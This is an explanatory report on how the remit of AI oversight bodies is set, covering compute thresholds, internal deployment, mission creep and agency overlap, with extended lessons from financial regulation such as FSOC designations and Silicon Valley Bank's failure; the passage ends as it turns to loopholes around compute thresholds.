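# Setting the Scope of AI Oversight Bodies

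## What sets the limits of an oversight body's remit

An AI oversight body is a public agency or office that collects information on AI developers, tests their models or enforces rules on them. The European Union has its AI Office, the US Commerce Department has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models, and New York has given the job to its Department of Financial Services. None of these bodies oversees all of AI. Each has a remit, meaning the persons, products and harms on which it may lawfully use its powers. Anything outside that remit is either handled by data protection, financial, product safety and other authorities or not overseen at all.

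A very wide remit leaves a small office watching thousands of firms and overlapping with agencies that already regulate them, while a very narrow one may narrowly exclude a dangerous system. In the United States, the legislature and the agency set the remit together. *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) explains that Congress usually defines the key terms, which determine how far an agency's authority goes. The agency then writes regulations concrete enough for a company to tell whether they apply to it. Both can amend their texts later.

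### Five choices

A law on AI oversight has to specify which parties, models, harms, and stages of a model's life it covers, and which powers the oversight body gets. Drafters don't always decide these questions one at a time, and the answer to one can change the answer to another.

A law can put duties on the companies that develop AI models, the businesses that build products with them, or the people who use them. It can also exempt small firms, as many laws do, but size is an awkward measure for AI companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, warns that a test based on something like head count could miss the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and perhaps Anthropic and OpenAI too. Such a test would also cover big, old companies from other industries that are only trying AI out. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a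 think tank, still prefers to regulate large developers as businesses, as US law regulates insurers and financial firms, though it would pick out the firms that build the most powerful models.

Recent laws mostly single out frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, but each law defines the term differently. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since rescinded, had two definitions. One described a model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. The other set a threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training, but lowered it to 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, so this definition also reflected a judgment about harms.

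US frontier AI laws tend to target catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or very large property loss caused in ways the law lists. The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. Neither term covers every harm people complain about. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) points to discrimination, deepfakes and scams, none of which require a frontier model. A remit limited to frontier models will miss most of these harms, however well it is drafted. That may be fine if another authority already handles them.

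An oversight body's remit depends partly on which stages of a model's life it covers, which is easy to overlook. A developer trains a model, may use it inside the company for months, and then releases it to customers, who put it to their own uses. Older product law attaches most duties to the moment of sale. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that this misses a good deal, because companies often run models internally with fewer safeguards and with access to code and infrastructure that no customer would get. They compare four measures from 2025. A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, defines "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody, so its ban on non-compliant deployment doesn't cover models used only internally. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to submit quarterly summaries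 of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Both also call for a review before a developer uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines that word. Kwon and Casper think the EU Act would cover most working internal models, since it includes systems put into service for the provider's own use. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the same question as open.

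The last choice is which powers to give the body, and inadequate powers can undermine the other four choices. New York requires large developers to register, which gives officials a list of companies, but California has no such requirement. Both states receive summaries of internal risk assessments but not the evaluation data behind them, and Kwon and Casper find no mechanism in either law for checking a summary against what the company actually does. The federal bill would go much further by letting the Department of Energy demand code, training data and the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). But the department would have to know which companies to ask, and a model that is never released gives no outward sign that it exists. On Kwon and Casper's reading, a developer could break the law for years until someone inside the company spoke up.

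### Thresholds, and two ways of getting them wrong

A scope trigger is the fact that brings a developer or model within an oversight body's remit. Very often the trigger is a threshold, which Bommasani and colleagues define as a simple decision rule that applies more scrutiny to whatever exceeds a set value of a measured quantity. They sort the quantities that could be used for AI into four groups: properties of the developer (staff, revenue), resources used in training (money, computation), properties of the model (test results) and the model's impact (number of users). The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

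Because risk mostly rises gradually, any threshold leads to two kinds of mistake. It is over-inclusive where it covers firms or models that the law has no reason to cover, and under-inclusive where it misses ones that the law was written for. Legislators can't count either kind of mistake until they have said what the law is for, so Bommasani and colleagues tell them to decide on the purpose before choosing a metric.

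A law's scope can depend on whether its criteria are joined by "or" or "and". *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, compares two versions of a California bill, SB 1047. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations *or* if it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that many operations. The second criterion guarded against under-inclusion, since better methods might later produce equally capable models with less computing. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, the final version, which the governor vetoed, covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 operations *and* cost over $100 million. The cost threshold guarded against over-inclusion, since computing gets cheaper and modest firms would one day be able to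 afford a run of that size. The change made no practical difference at the time, because any run that large already cost more than $100 million.

A developer can estimate computation before training begins, but it has test results only once the model exists and a user count only after release. A law that requires precautions during training therefore can't base its scope on the number of users. Who does the measuring also matters. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York law on AI that let companies decide for themselves whether they were in scope, and as a result hardly any of them complied.

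### Working out training compute

Most AI laws with a numerical trigger use training compute, the total arithmetic that computers perform to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, set out the usual estimate. A model has parameters, the adjustable numbers that training tunes, and it learns from tokens, which are short pieces of text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. That gives six:

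training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^12 parameters (a trillion) on 2 × 10^13 tokens (20 trillion). Then

6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

This model's compute is twelve times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and 20% above the 10^26 threshold that California and New York both use. The formula, six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, also reproduces one of the Commission's own worked examples. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports a figure of 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP for a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which matches the formula's result.

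That 20% margin is smaller than the typical difference between two methods of estimating compute. Besides using the formula, a developer can multiply the number of chips, their top speed, the length of the run and the share of that speed they actually achieved. When Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models, the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. If the hardware method gave a result lower by that much, the estimate for the example model would be roughly 8.6 × 10^25, above the EU threshold but below the American one. The estimate also depends on the model's design, because some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only the active ones. With a tenth of its parameters active, the same trillion-parameter model would need 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, well below New York's threshold.

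Legislators use training compute as a proxy for capability because models trained with more compute have generally been better at predicting text and at a broad range of tasks. Developers can also know the amount of compute, and outsiders can to some extent check it, before there is any model to test. Compute indicates risk only indirectly, however, because capability is itself only a rough guide to risk.

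### Mission creep

A remit that fits when a law passes may not fit five years later. Mission creep is the gradual spread of a body's work beyond its original purpose. *Mission Creep*, a glossary entry from the think tank Paragon Health Institute, lists higher spending, duplicated effort and unjustified acquisition of power among the problems people attribute to it. The term covers at least four processes, and a safeguard against one may not prevent another.

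A legislature can expand an oversight body's remit by adding duties. For example, an office set up to read safety reports from a handful of frontier developers might be assigned complaints about companion chatbots a year later, and software in schools after that. Each addition is lawful and may be sensible on its own, but together they become a problem if the office's budget and expertise stay the same.

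An agency can also read its existing law broadly. In 2010 the US Department of Energy had authority over "small electric motors" and defined them as motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was not small. The department won because a federal court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, which was enough under the doctrine of the time, known as *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court has since abandoned that doctrine in *Loper Bright*, and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* concludes that a rule like this would be harder to defend today unless Congress had explicitly told the agency to define the term. Broad readings sometimes failed even before *Loper Bright*. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2023), the Supreme Court found the environmental agency's definition of waterways too broad, as the Bill of Rights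 Institute's *The Expansion of Federal Regulation of the Economy and Society* recounts. To explain why officials might stretch a statute, *Agency, Activism, and the Expansion of the Regulatory State* offers an economic model in which people who want more regulation are drawn to work at the agency, and the courts hold them back. The model describes a mechanism but does not measure how often this happens.

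In a crisis, a government may give an oversight body a temporary task that nobody had planned for it, because the body has people who understand the technology. This becomes mission creep if the body keeps the task after the emergency without anyone deciding that it should. Urgency can also let agencies skip some of the procedure that would normally force such a decision. US agencies must generally publish a proposed regulation and take comments, but they can skip steps for "good cause". In October 2023 the Commerce Department's export control bureau waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule against selling certain advanced AI chips to China. The bureau was already responsible for export control, so this example illustrates the shortened procedure but not the temporary task.

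A fixed trigger can become outdated without anyone acting, because the technology moves past it. US export controls in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by its speed. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the figure, the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly, and eventually the measure became useless. The EU's 10^25 threshold has begun to become outdated in the same way. People who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would be subject to it. Sexton, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, counts at least 30 models over the threshold by June 2025 and projects 357 by 2030. These figures don't directly contradict the drafters' assumption, since one provider may have several models. Still, Erben and colleagues thought that 10^25 already caught too many models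 and advised 10^26, partly because a regulator can only evaluate so many properly. In April 2026 the Commission had not committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

An oversight body's remit can grow deliberately rather than by creep. California, for example, has amended its data breach law several times to cover more kinds of information, each time on evidence of new threats. Growth is deliberate, roughly, when someone with the authority to change the remit does so openly, gives reasons, and considers whether the body can do the extra work. By that test, an act of the legislature can still be creep, and an agency's update can be proper. For AI incident reporting, Bommasani and colleagues recommend planning for growth from the start. They would begin with a narrow list of harms, so that important reports aren't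 lost among trivial ones, and review the list as reports arrive.

Who should be able to change the thresholds is a separate question. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the EU Act lets the Commission amend its thresholds, while SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment. Many legislators distrust the EU's approach. The Institute for Law & AI, commenting on a draft of the California report, accepts the concern that agencies with wide discretion will use their powers in contexts nobody intended. It proposes keeping the discretion but limiting it through scheduled reviews, a set procedure, and restrictions on what an update may change. SB 1047's final text had a similar restriction. An agency could have changed the compute threshold from 2027, but only a new statute could have changed the $100 million floor.

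### Overlap, gaps and the usual remedies

Overlap means that two or more bodies hold power over the same conduct. If a bank's AI assistant discloses customers' details, the data protection authority, the bank supervisor and an AI oversight body might each open a case. Scholars of regulation disagree about whether that is waste or useful insurance. A gap is conduct over which no body holds effective power. The federal bill's duty to cooperate would apply on paper to many purely internal models, but an official who can't learn that a model exists has no effective power over it. One system can involve both an overlap and a gap, if three agencies can act on what it does to customers but none can look at how the developer uses it.

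Legislators have five common remedies.

| Remedy | What the law does | Where it can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exclusive competence | Gives one body sole power over a subject | If that body does nothing, nobody else may step in |
| Lead agency | Leaves several bodies with power but puts one in charge of a case | The others may have different priorities |
| Duty to consult | Makes a body ask another's view before it acts | It can listen and carry on regardless |
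| Information sharing | Allows or requires bodies to pass reports to each other | The recipient may lack the staff or the power to use them |
| Preemption | Displaces US state law with federal law | A harm that only state law covered may end up with no law |

Exclusive competence and preemption remove overlap by taking power away from someone, so they are the two most likely to leave a gap in oversight. Sexton favours a single federal standard for frontier models because developers release them across state borders, but wants the states to align their rules until Congress acts. Information sharing takes away no one's power and is probably the easiest to agree on. For example, two health agencies jointly run the US vaccine safety database. SB 53 allows but does not require California officials to forward developers' reports to other agencies.

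Sharing can also show that existing powers already cover a supposed gap. Bommasani and colleagues expect that some harms in incident reports will fall under an existing regulator's powers, in which case the state needs no new AI authority for them. California began checking for such powers in 2023, when an executive order required state agencies to review their authority under existing law.

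## What older regulators show: bank supervision and overlapping agencies

Financial regulators were trying to single out the most dangerous firms in their industry long before AI oversight bodies existed. After the 2008 crisis, the US Congress wanted stricter supervision of firms whose collapse could spread harm through the whole financial system, a danger known as systemic risk. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed stricter rules on any bank holding company (a company that owns a bank) with at least $50 billion in assets. For other financial firms, it created a committee, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, to decide case by case which ones needed stricter supervision. Congress has since raised the bank threshold to $250 billion, and no firm remains on the council's list.

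### Designating firms one at a time

The Financial Stability Oversight Council brings together the heads of the federal financial agencies and is chaired by the Treasury Secretary. Congress created it partly because of AIG, an insurance group that the government rescued in 2008 after heavy losses on derivatives. State regulators supervised AIG's insurance subsidiaries, while the federal agency responsible for the whole group specialised in savings banks, so in effect neither adequately supervised the derivatives business.

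The Council's latest proposal on designation, published in the Federal Register (2026), restates the legal test. The Council can put a non-bank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if serious financial distress at the company could threaten US financial stability, or if the company's activities could do so because of their size, concentration or links to other firms, among other things. Two-thirds of the voting members, including the chair, must agree. The test has no dollar figure, and the statute doesn't define a "threat to the financial stability of the United States", so the Council has had to define it.

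The Council has used this power on four companies: the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife, and GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric. It designated AIG and GE Capital in July 2013, Prudential that September, and MetLife in December 2014. The Council voted nine to one to designate MetLife, and the dissenter held the seat that Congress had reserved for an insurance expert. Designation meant heavier reporting and stress tests. Of the three insurers, only MetLife went to court, according to Business Insurance (2016).

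Judge Rosemary Collyer struck down MetLife's designation in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016). She accepted that the Council could designate a company like MetLife (Simpson Thacher, *MetLife Wins Court Ruling Removing FSOC's “Too-Big-to-Fail” Designation*, 2016), but she found the process "fatally flawed". The Council's 2012 guidance had promised to assess how vulnerable a company was to distress. In MetLife's case, the Council assumed distress and considered only the consequences. The guidance had also defined a threat as something that would seriously damage the wider economy, but the Council never showed that MetLife's failure would do so. An agency may change its reading of a statute if it explains why, but the Council denied having changed anything. Collyer also faulted it for refusing to consider what designation would cost MetLife.

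There is a decent case for ignoring a firm's likelihood of failure. Few people in 2006 would have called AIG vulnerable, and a test that requires signs of distress may pick out a firm only when it's too late to help. No higher court ruled on that argument, because the government dropped its appeal in January 2018, after a change of administration.

The other three designations ended too. The Council released GE Capital in June 2016, after the company had sold most of its lending business. Designation worked roughly as intended in that case, since the firm had made itself less dangerous in order to escape it. AIG left the list in 2017 and Prudential in 2018. Those removals are harder to interpret, because both the companies and the Council's membership had changed. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* notes that the Council hasn't designated any firm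 in over a decade.

Congress hasn't changed the designation test in that time, but the Council keeps rewriting its guidance on how to apply it. Under the 2019 version, the Council would begin with an "activities-based approach", looking for risky products and practices across the market and asking existing regulators to deal with them. It would designate a firm only if that didn't work, and only after assessing how likely the firm was to get into trouble and checking that the benefits of designation justified the costs. The 2023 guidance dropped all of these conditions. In March 2026 the Council voted unanimously to propose bringing them back (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). The proposal would also raise the threshold for a threat, from events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for the economy to ones that could do the economy "severe damage". The law firm Debevoise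 concludes in *Back to the Future* (2026) that the proposal would lengthen and narrow the path to designation. In July the Council was still working on a final version, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026).

The argument for starting with activities is that designation burdens one company while its competitors carry on with the same practice. Existing regulators also tend to know more about the firms and products involved. The trouble is that the Council can't make those regulators do anything. Under the 2026 proposal it could ask an agency in writing for a plan and set a deadline for the reply, and it can already publish recommendations, but these aren't binding. Some firms have no regulator with the necessary powers in the first place, and the 2019 guidance gave this as an example of when designation might still be justified. (The choice between supervising firms and supervising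 what they do also divides people who want to regulate AI companies as entities.)

The Council's agenda has grown while its power to designate has gone unused. In July it heard about a geopolitical risk exercise and the work of its AI group. Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) reports that in September it discussed fraud against households and approved a $9.3 million budget for fiscal year 2027. The 2026 proposal would also have the Council consider whether financial regulation might itself threaten stability by holding back growth. None of this is clearly improper, since the statute tells the Council to look for emerging threats. But it's an odd kind of mission creep, because the Council is taking on more subjects while using less of its power over firms.

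### Silicon Valley Bank and the $250 billion line

Stricter rules applied automatically, without a committee's decision, to any bank company with more than $50 billion in assets. The company had to meet stricter requirements on capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) and liquidity (cash and assets that a bank can quickly turn into cash), undergo stress tests, and plan for its own failure. Critics argued that this threshold caught regional banks with fairly simple businesses. In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve keep applying stricter rules to banks between $100 billion and $250 billion if it saw a need.

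The Fed used this discretion in its 2019 "tailoring rule," which sorted large banks into four categories by size and other signs of risk, such as foreign business and short-term borrowing from financial markets. Banks in the lowest category, Category IV, got the lightest version of the rules.

Silicon Valley Bank grew past these asset thresholds quickly. Its parent company had about $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 and about $211 billion two years later, largely because technology start-ups were depositing money they had raised from investors. The bank put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Most of its deposits were above the limit for deposit insurance, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money as soon as they saw signs of trouble. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew $42 billion. They asked for about $100 billion more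 the next day, and regulators closed the bank that morning.

The Federal Reserve later worked out which rules the bank would have faced without the 2018 and 2019 changes. The liquidity coverage ratio is the most useful of these for judging the changes. It is a bank's liquid assets divided by the net cash it would expect to lose over 30 days of stress, and a bank subject to the full rule must keep the ratio at 100% or more.

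| Requirement | Rules in force when the bank failed | Rules without the 2018–19 changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | Did not apply | Full rule applies; the bank is at 91% in December 2022 and 83% in February 2023 |
| Unrealised losses on bonds available for sale | Bank may leave them out of its capital | Losses count, cutting the main capital ratio from 12.1% to 10.4% |
| First stress test by the Fed | 2024 | 2020 |
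| The bank's own liquidity stress tests | Every quarter | Every month |

Under the old rules, the full liquidity and capital requirements applied to firms with either $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure. Silicon Valley Bank never reached $250 billion in assets, but it passed the foreign exposure threshold in 2020, so it would have been covered.

Some requirements that did apply came too late. The bank's first stress test by the Fed was due in 2024 because the rules gave newly covered banks time to adjust. In December 2022 the bank's short-term market funding reached $50 billion, which meant that a reduced version of the liquidity ratio would apply, but only from the last quarter of 2023. These phase-in periods were too long for a bank that tripled in size in two years, though they would suit one growing by 5% a year.

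Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led its review of the failure, which was published that April (Federal Reserve, 2023). The Federal Reserve blamed the bank's directors and managers for failing to manage their risks, and its own supervisors for not grasping how vulnerable the bank was and not doing enough about the problems they did find. It also blamed the tailoring rule and a change in supervisory policy for lowering standards and making supervisors less assertive. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, stricter rules might not have prevented the failure, but they would probably have made the bank more resilient.

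Defenders of the higher threshold reply that it had little to do with the failure. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* reports the argument that the stricter rules cover fairly few issues, and that ordinary supervision, which applies to all banks, was more likely to catch risks like these. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* argues that the review should have blamed inflation and the Fed's own tightening instead of the 2018 reform. The Fed's stress tests at the time also assumed that interest rates would fall in a crisis, so passing one in 2021 or 2022 would have revealed little about a bank's vulnerability to rising rates.

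The figures partly support these defenders. To meet the full liquidity ratio in February 2023, the bank would have needed about $14 billion more in liquid assets, and customers tried to withdraw about ten times that in two days. Its capital ratio would have stayed well above the required 7% even if it had counted the losses on its available-for-sale bonds.

Still, the ratio could have served as a warning. The Fed estimates that the bank would have been below 100% at every month-end from March 2022 until it failed, though it also points out that the bank might have managed its money differently under the rule. The bank would have had to publish the ratio every quarter, so outsiders could have seen a breach even if supervisors said nothing. This is a point in favour of the stricter rules, particularly if supervisors were as hesitant as the Fed's critics now argue.

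A second review, which the Fed commissioned from the firm Starling, emphasises that hesitancy. Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor, presented its preliminary findings in September 2026. According to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026), the review found that supervisors knew, or should have known, about the main weaknesses by March 2022, but delayed because of a "culture of risk aversion" and confusion over who could decide. The review concluded that neither the 2018 changes nor any directive from Randal Quarles, Barr's predecessor, caused the delay. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had objected that Starling had ties to Quarles, said the review rewrote history. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) had argued in June that the Fed's first review confirmed that Quarles's efforts to change supervisory culture had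 affected staff.

The new findings deserve some caution. The Fed hadn't released the full report when Bowman presented them, and *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes them as mainly an assessment of three earlier government reviews. They are also mostly about why supervisors were slow, which doesn't rule out that the rules were too weak as well.

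The collapse also raises doubts about using size to measure systemic risk. The rules had treated Silicon Valley Bank as one of the less dangerous large banks, yet its failure and that of Signature Bank led the government to invoke an exception for systemic risk and guarantee all deposits at both banks. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the danger came more from runs spreading to other banks than from direct financial links. None of the tailoring rule's indicators measured how much of a bank's deposits were uninsured or how fast the bank was growing.

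### Moving the lines again in 2026

Under the Fed's current rules, requirements begin at $100 billion in assets and step up at $250 billion and $700 billion. The Fed now plans to raise the top threshold to about $1 trillion, and the threshold for some of the requirements that begin at $100 billion to about $150 billion, according to Reuters' *US Fed plans to raise bank oversight thresholds, sources say* (2026). In June, two bank lobby groups had asked for an increase to reflect growth and inflation since 2019, followed by automatic adjustments, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge Fed to modernize regulatory tailoring thresholds* (2026). Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026) reports that Bowman said in October the Fed would consider proposals to adjust fixed-dollar thresholds every five years.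 Five-year adjustments were still under consideration on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

Banks say that crossing $100 billion in assets can cost them tens of millions of dollars a year in staff, systems and reporting. This gives a bank at $95 billion a reason to stop growing or put off a merger. Reuters counts only 33 acquisitions in ten years by banks with $50 billion to $700 billion in assets, and its sources expect more if the thresholds change. Other factors also discourage bank mergers, so the count doesn't show how many deals the thresholds prevented.

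Indexing a threshold to the size of the economy is much less drastic than what Congress did in 2018, when it raised the threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion in one step. Under indexing, a bank that grows at the same rate as the economy stays on the same side of the threshold, whereas Congress chose to apply strict supervision to fewer banks. But indexing assumes that the original number was about right, and Silicon Valley Bank's failure is a reason to doubt that. Because nominal GDP rarely falls, an indexed threshold would also rarely fall, which makes it similar to, but milder than, the raise-only thresholds in some AI bills.

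### What happens when agencies share a subject

Silicon Valley Bank had two main supervisors, the Federal Reserve and California's state banking department, and neither got it to fix its problems in time. Whether two agencies are better than one is an old question in administrative law.

Jacob Gersen's *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law* (2006) treats the division of power as something legislators can design. They can assign a subject to one agency or several, and they can assign all of it or leave part of it to no agency, which Gersen calls underlap. Two agencies that share a subject may compete, and each has a reason to build expertise because the better-informed agency is more likely to get its way. Legislators can also check what one agency tells them against what the other says. But sharing can also discourage effort, because an agency may study a problem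 for years and then see its rival make the decision, or it may simply leave the work to its rival.

Competition between regulators can produce bad results when firms can choose their regulator. Before 2008, a US lender could change its federal supervisor by changing its charter type, and supervisors depended on fees from the firms they supervised. In 2007, the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was also responsible for supervising AIG. Congress abolished the office in the Dodd-Frank Act.

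The best argument for overlap is that a second agency may catch what the first one misses. The political scientist Martin Landau made this case in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), comparing agencies to the backup systems in an aircraft. Suppose each of two agencies misses a dangerous firm one time in five. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss it is

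0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04,

or one in twenty-five. If both agencies read the same company reports and share the same assumptions, they will tend to miss the same firms, and the chance stays close to one in five. Overlap therefore helps most when the agencies have different information or different reasons to worry.

A backup regulator also needs the power to act. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was the main supervisor of Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insured the bank's deposits and stood to lose money if it failed. FDIC examiners were more pessimistic about the bank than the OTS was, but the OTS resisted their requests for more access, and their concerns made little difference.

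In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi argue that agencies with overlapping powers should usually coordinate better rather than merge. They say merging is politically difficult and often just moves a conflict inside a single organisation. They favour duties to consult, formal agreements between agencies, joint rules and direction from the White House. In one of their examples, the Environmental Protection Agency regulates greenhouse gases from vehicles, and the highway safety agency sets fuel economy standards. A car's carbon emissions depend mostly on how much fuel it burns, so separate rules could have made carmakers satisfy two different tests of nearly the same thing. In 2010 the agencies wrote the rules together. Each kept its own powers, which also preserves the benefit of having a second agency examine the same problem. But coordination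 takes staff time, and agencies that disagree about the goal may sign an agreement and ignore it.

Another way to avoid overlap is to give one agency several goals. Eric Biber's *Too Many Things to Do* (2009) explains the problem with this. An agency has limited time, and its overseers reward what they can see, so it will tend to favor goals that are easy to measure over those that aren't, especially when the two conflict. The US Forest Service, for example, had to supply timber as well as protect wildlife and recreation. Timber sales were easy to count, and for decades timber tended to take priority. An AI office told to attract investment and prevent disasters would be under similar pressure to favor investment, because nobody can count the disasters it prevents.

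Splitting the agency doesn't remove the conflict, because someone still has to choose between the timber and the wildlife. Biber considers making a second agency responsible for the neglected goal and letting it comment on the first agency's decisions or block them. The wildlife agencies have a similar role under the Endangered Species Act. So overlap can result from uncoordinated remits, but it can also be a remedy for a remit that is too wide.

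Measurable work can crowd out important work even when an agency has a single goal. According to The Ritz Herald's *Fed's Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*, Bowman said in an October speech that supervisors had raised 54 formal matters with Silicon Valley Bank from 2019 until its failure, and that none addressed its core financial risks. Bowman wants narrower supervisory priorities and has an interest in telling the story this way. But 54 findings is a lot of work to do on a bank without addressing the causes of its failure.

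### Measuring the cost of overlap

Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2025), in *Regulatory Fragmentation*, tried to measure what overlap costs companies. They collected the rules, proposed rules and notices published from 1994 to 2019 in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal. They sorted this text into 100 topics using a statistical method that groups words that tend to appear together. They then identified which agencies wrote about each topic and estimated how exposed each company was to it. A company has a high fragmentation score if its business depends on topics that many agencies write about. Two companies facing the same amount of regulation could have very different scores if one answers mostly to a single agency and the other to six.

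Companies with more fragmented oversight had higher costs and lower productivity, profits and growth. Fewer new firms entered industries with fragmented oversight, and small firms were more likely to leave. Affected firms also hired more people, apparently to deal with the extra requirements, according to Drexel LeBow's *Regulators and Gatekeepers*. Duplication explained part of the effect, but inconsistency between agencies mattered more. This supports Freeman and Rossi's preference for coordination. If conflicting demands are the main cause of the added costs, agencies can remove much of those costs by agreeing on their demands, without giving up any powers.

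The study measures costs to companies but not benefits to the public. If a second agency prevents a bank run or a poisoning, the fragmentation score still goes up, and the prevented harm isn't counted. The Federal Register is also an imperfect guide to overlap, because two agencies can write about the same topic without regulating the same conduct, and it doesn't contain state law, which matters a great deal for AI. Fragmentation may also not explain all of the higher costs, since more agencies may get involved in an industry because it's complicated or in trouble, and such an industry might have had higher costs anyway. The results are good evidence that fragmentation is expensive for firms, but they don't show whether a particular overlap is worth having.

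A separate study, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Effects of Regulatory Fragmentation on Takeover Targets*, found something closer to a benefit in company takeovers, where fragmented oversight stops marginal deals but also screens which deals go ahead.

### How courts confine agencies

An agency that sees a gap may try to fill it by reading its statute broadly. US courts have become less willing to allow this, and three Supreme Court decisions account for much of the change.

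In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), the Supreme Court stopped the Food and Drug Administration from regulating tobacco. The agency had argued that nicotine was a drug and cigarettes were devices for delivering it, which fits the words of the statute quite well. But the statute required the agency to keep unsafe products off the market, so on this reading it would have had to ban cigarettes. Congress had passed several laws that assumed cigarettes would stay on sale, and the Court concluded that it had never meant to give the agency power to regulate tobacco. Congress granted that power in 2009, thirteen years after the agency first claimed it.

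*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) concerned a plan to cut carbon emissions by moving electricity generation from coal to gas and renewables. The Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress, not just a vague phrase in an old statute, before it decides a question of great economic and political importance. This principle is called the major questions doctrine. Supporters say the doctrine leaves large decisions with elected legislators. Critics answer that Congress writes broad language because it can't foresee new problems, and that a gap may stay open for years while Congress fails to act.

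*Loper Bright* (2024), which ended the *Chevron* deference described earlier, also affects smaller questions. Judges now decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, although they may still give weight to an agency's expertise. Congress can leave a decision to an agency, but courts will decide whether it did so and where the limits are.

This matters for the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which has spent more than a decade revising its definition of a phrase that Congress left undefined. The Council could argue that the statute gives it discretion by allowing designation when "the Council" determines that a firm could pose a threat. A designated firm would answer that the meaning of "threat" is a question of law for the judge. No court has settled the point, and none is likely to until the Council designates another firm.

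## Models, companies or uses: three proposals for what should trigger oversight

People who draft AI laws usually want a clearer trigger than the word "threat", one that a company can check for itself, but they disagree about what it should measure. Some would use the amount of computation that went into training a model. Others would use how much a company spends on AI research, or what someone does with the system. A rule on uses would cover a bank that screens loan applicants with a small model bought from a start-up, but a rule on frontier models or large developers would not.

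### Models above a compute threshold

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early and influential case for regulating models. Its 24 authors came from universities and think tanks, and from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. One of their examples was helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. They argued that such capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers can't reliably stop people from misusing a released model, and that the capabilities can spread quickly. They wanted safety standards for these models, registration and reporting by developers, and a way to enforce compliance, possibly through licences.

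Many of the precautions that Anderljung and colleagues proposed apply before anyone knows what a model can do, so their definition uses the word "could" rather than requiring proof of danger. They suggested training compute as "an initial way" to find the models that might qualify, but expected the scope to be refined later because better data and algorithms also improve models. They said their definition wasn't precise enough for a regulation. They left out narrow models, such as one that searches for toxic compounds, because they thought more targeted rules would suit those better.

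Legislators then wrote the filter into law. The EU, for example, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has the capabilities that bring extra duties. This gives developers a reason to stay below the threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four ways they can get more capability without crossing it.

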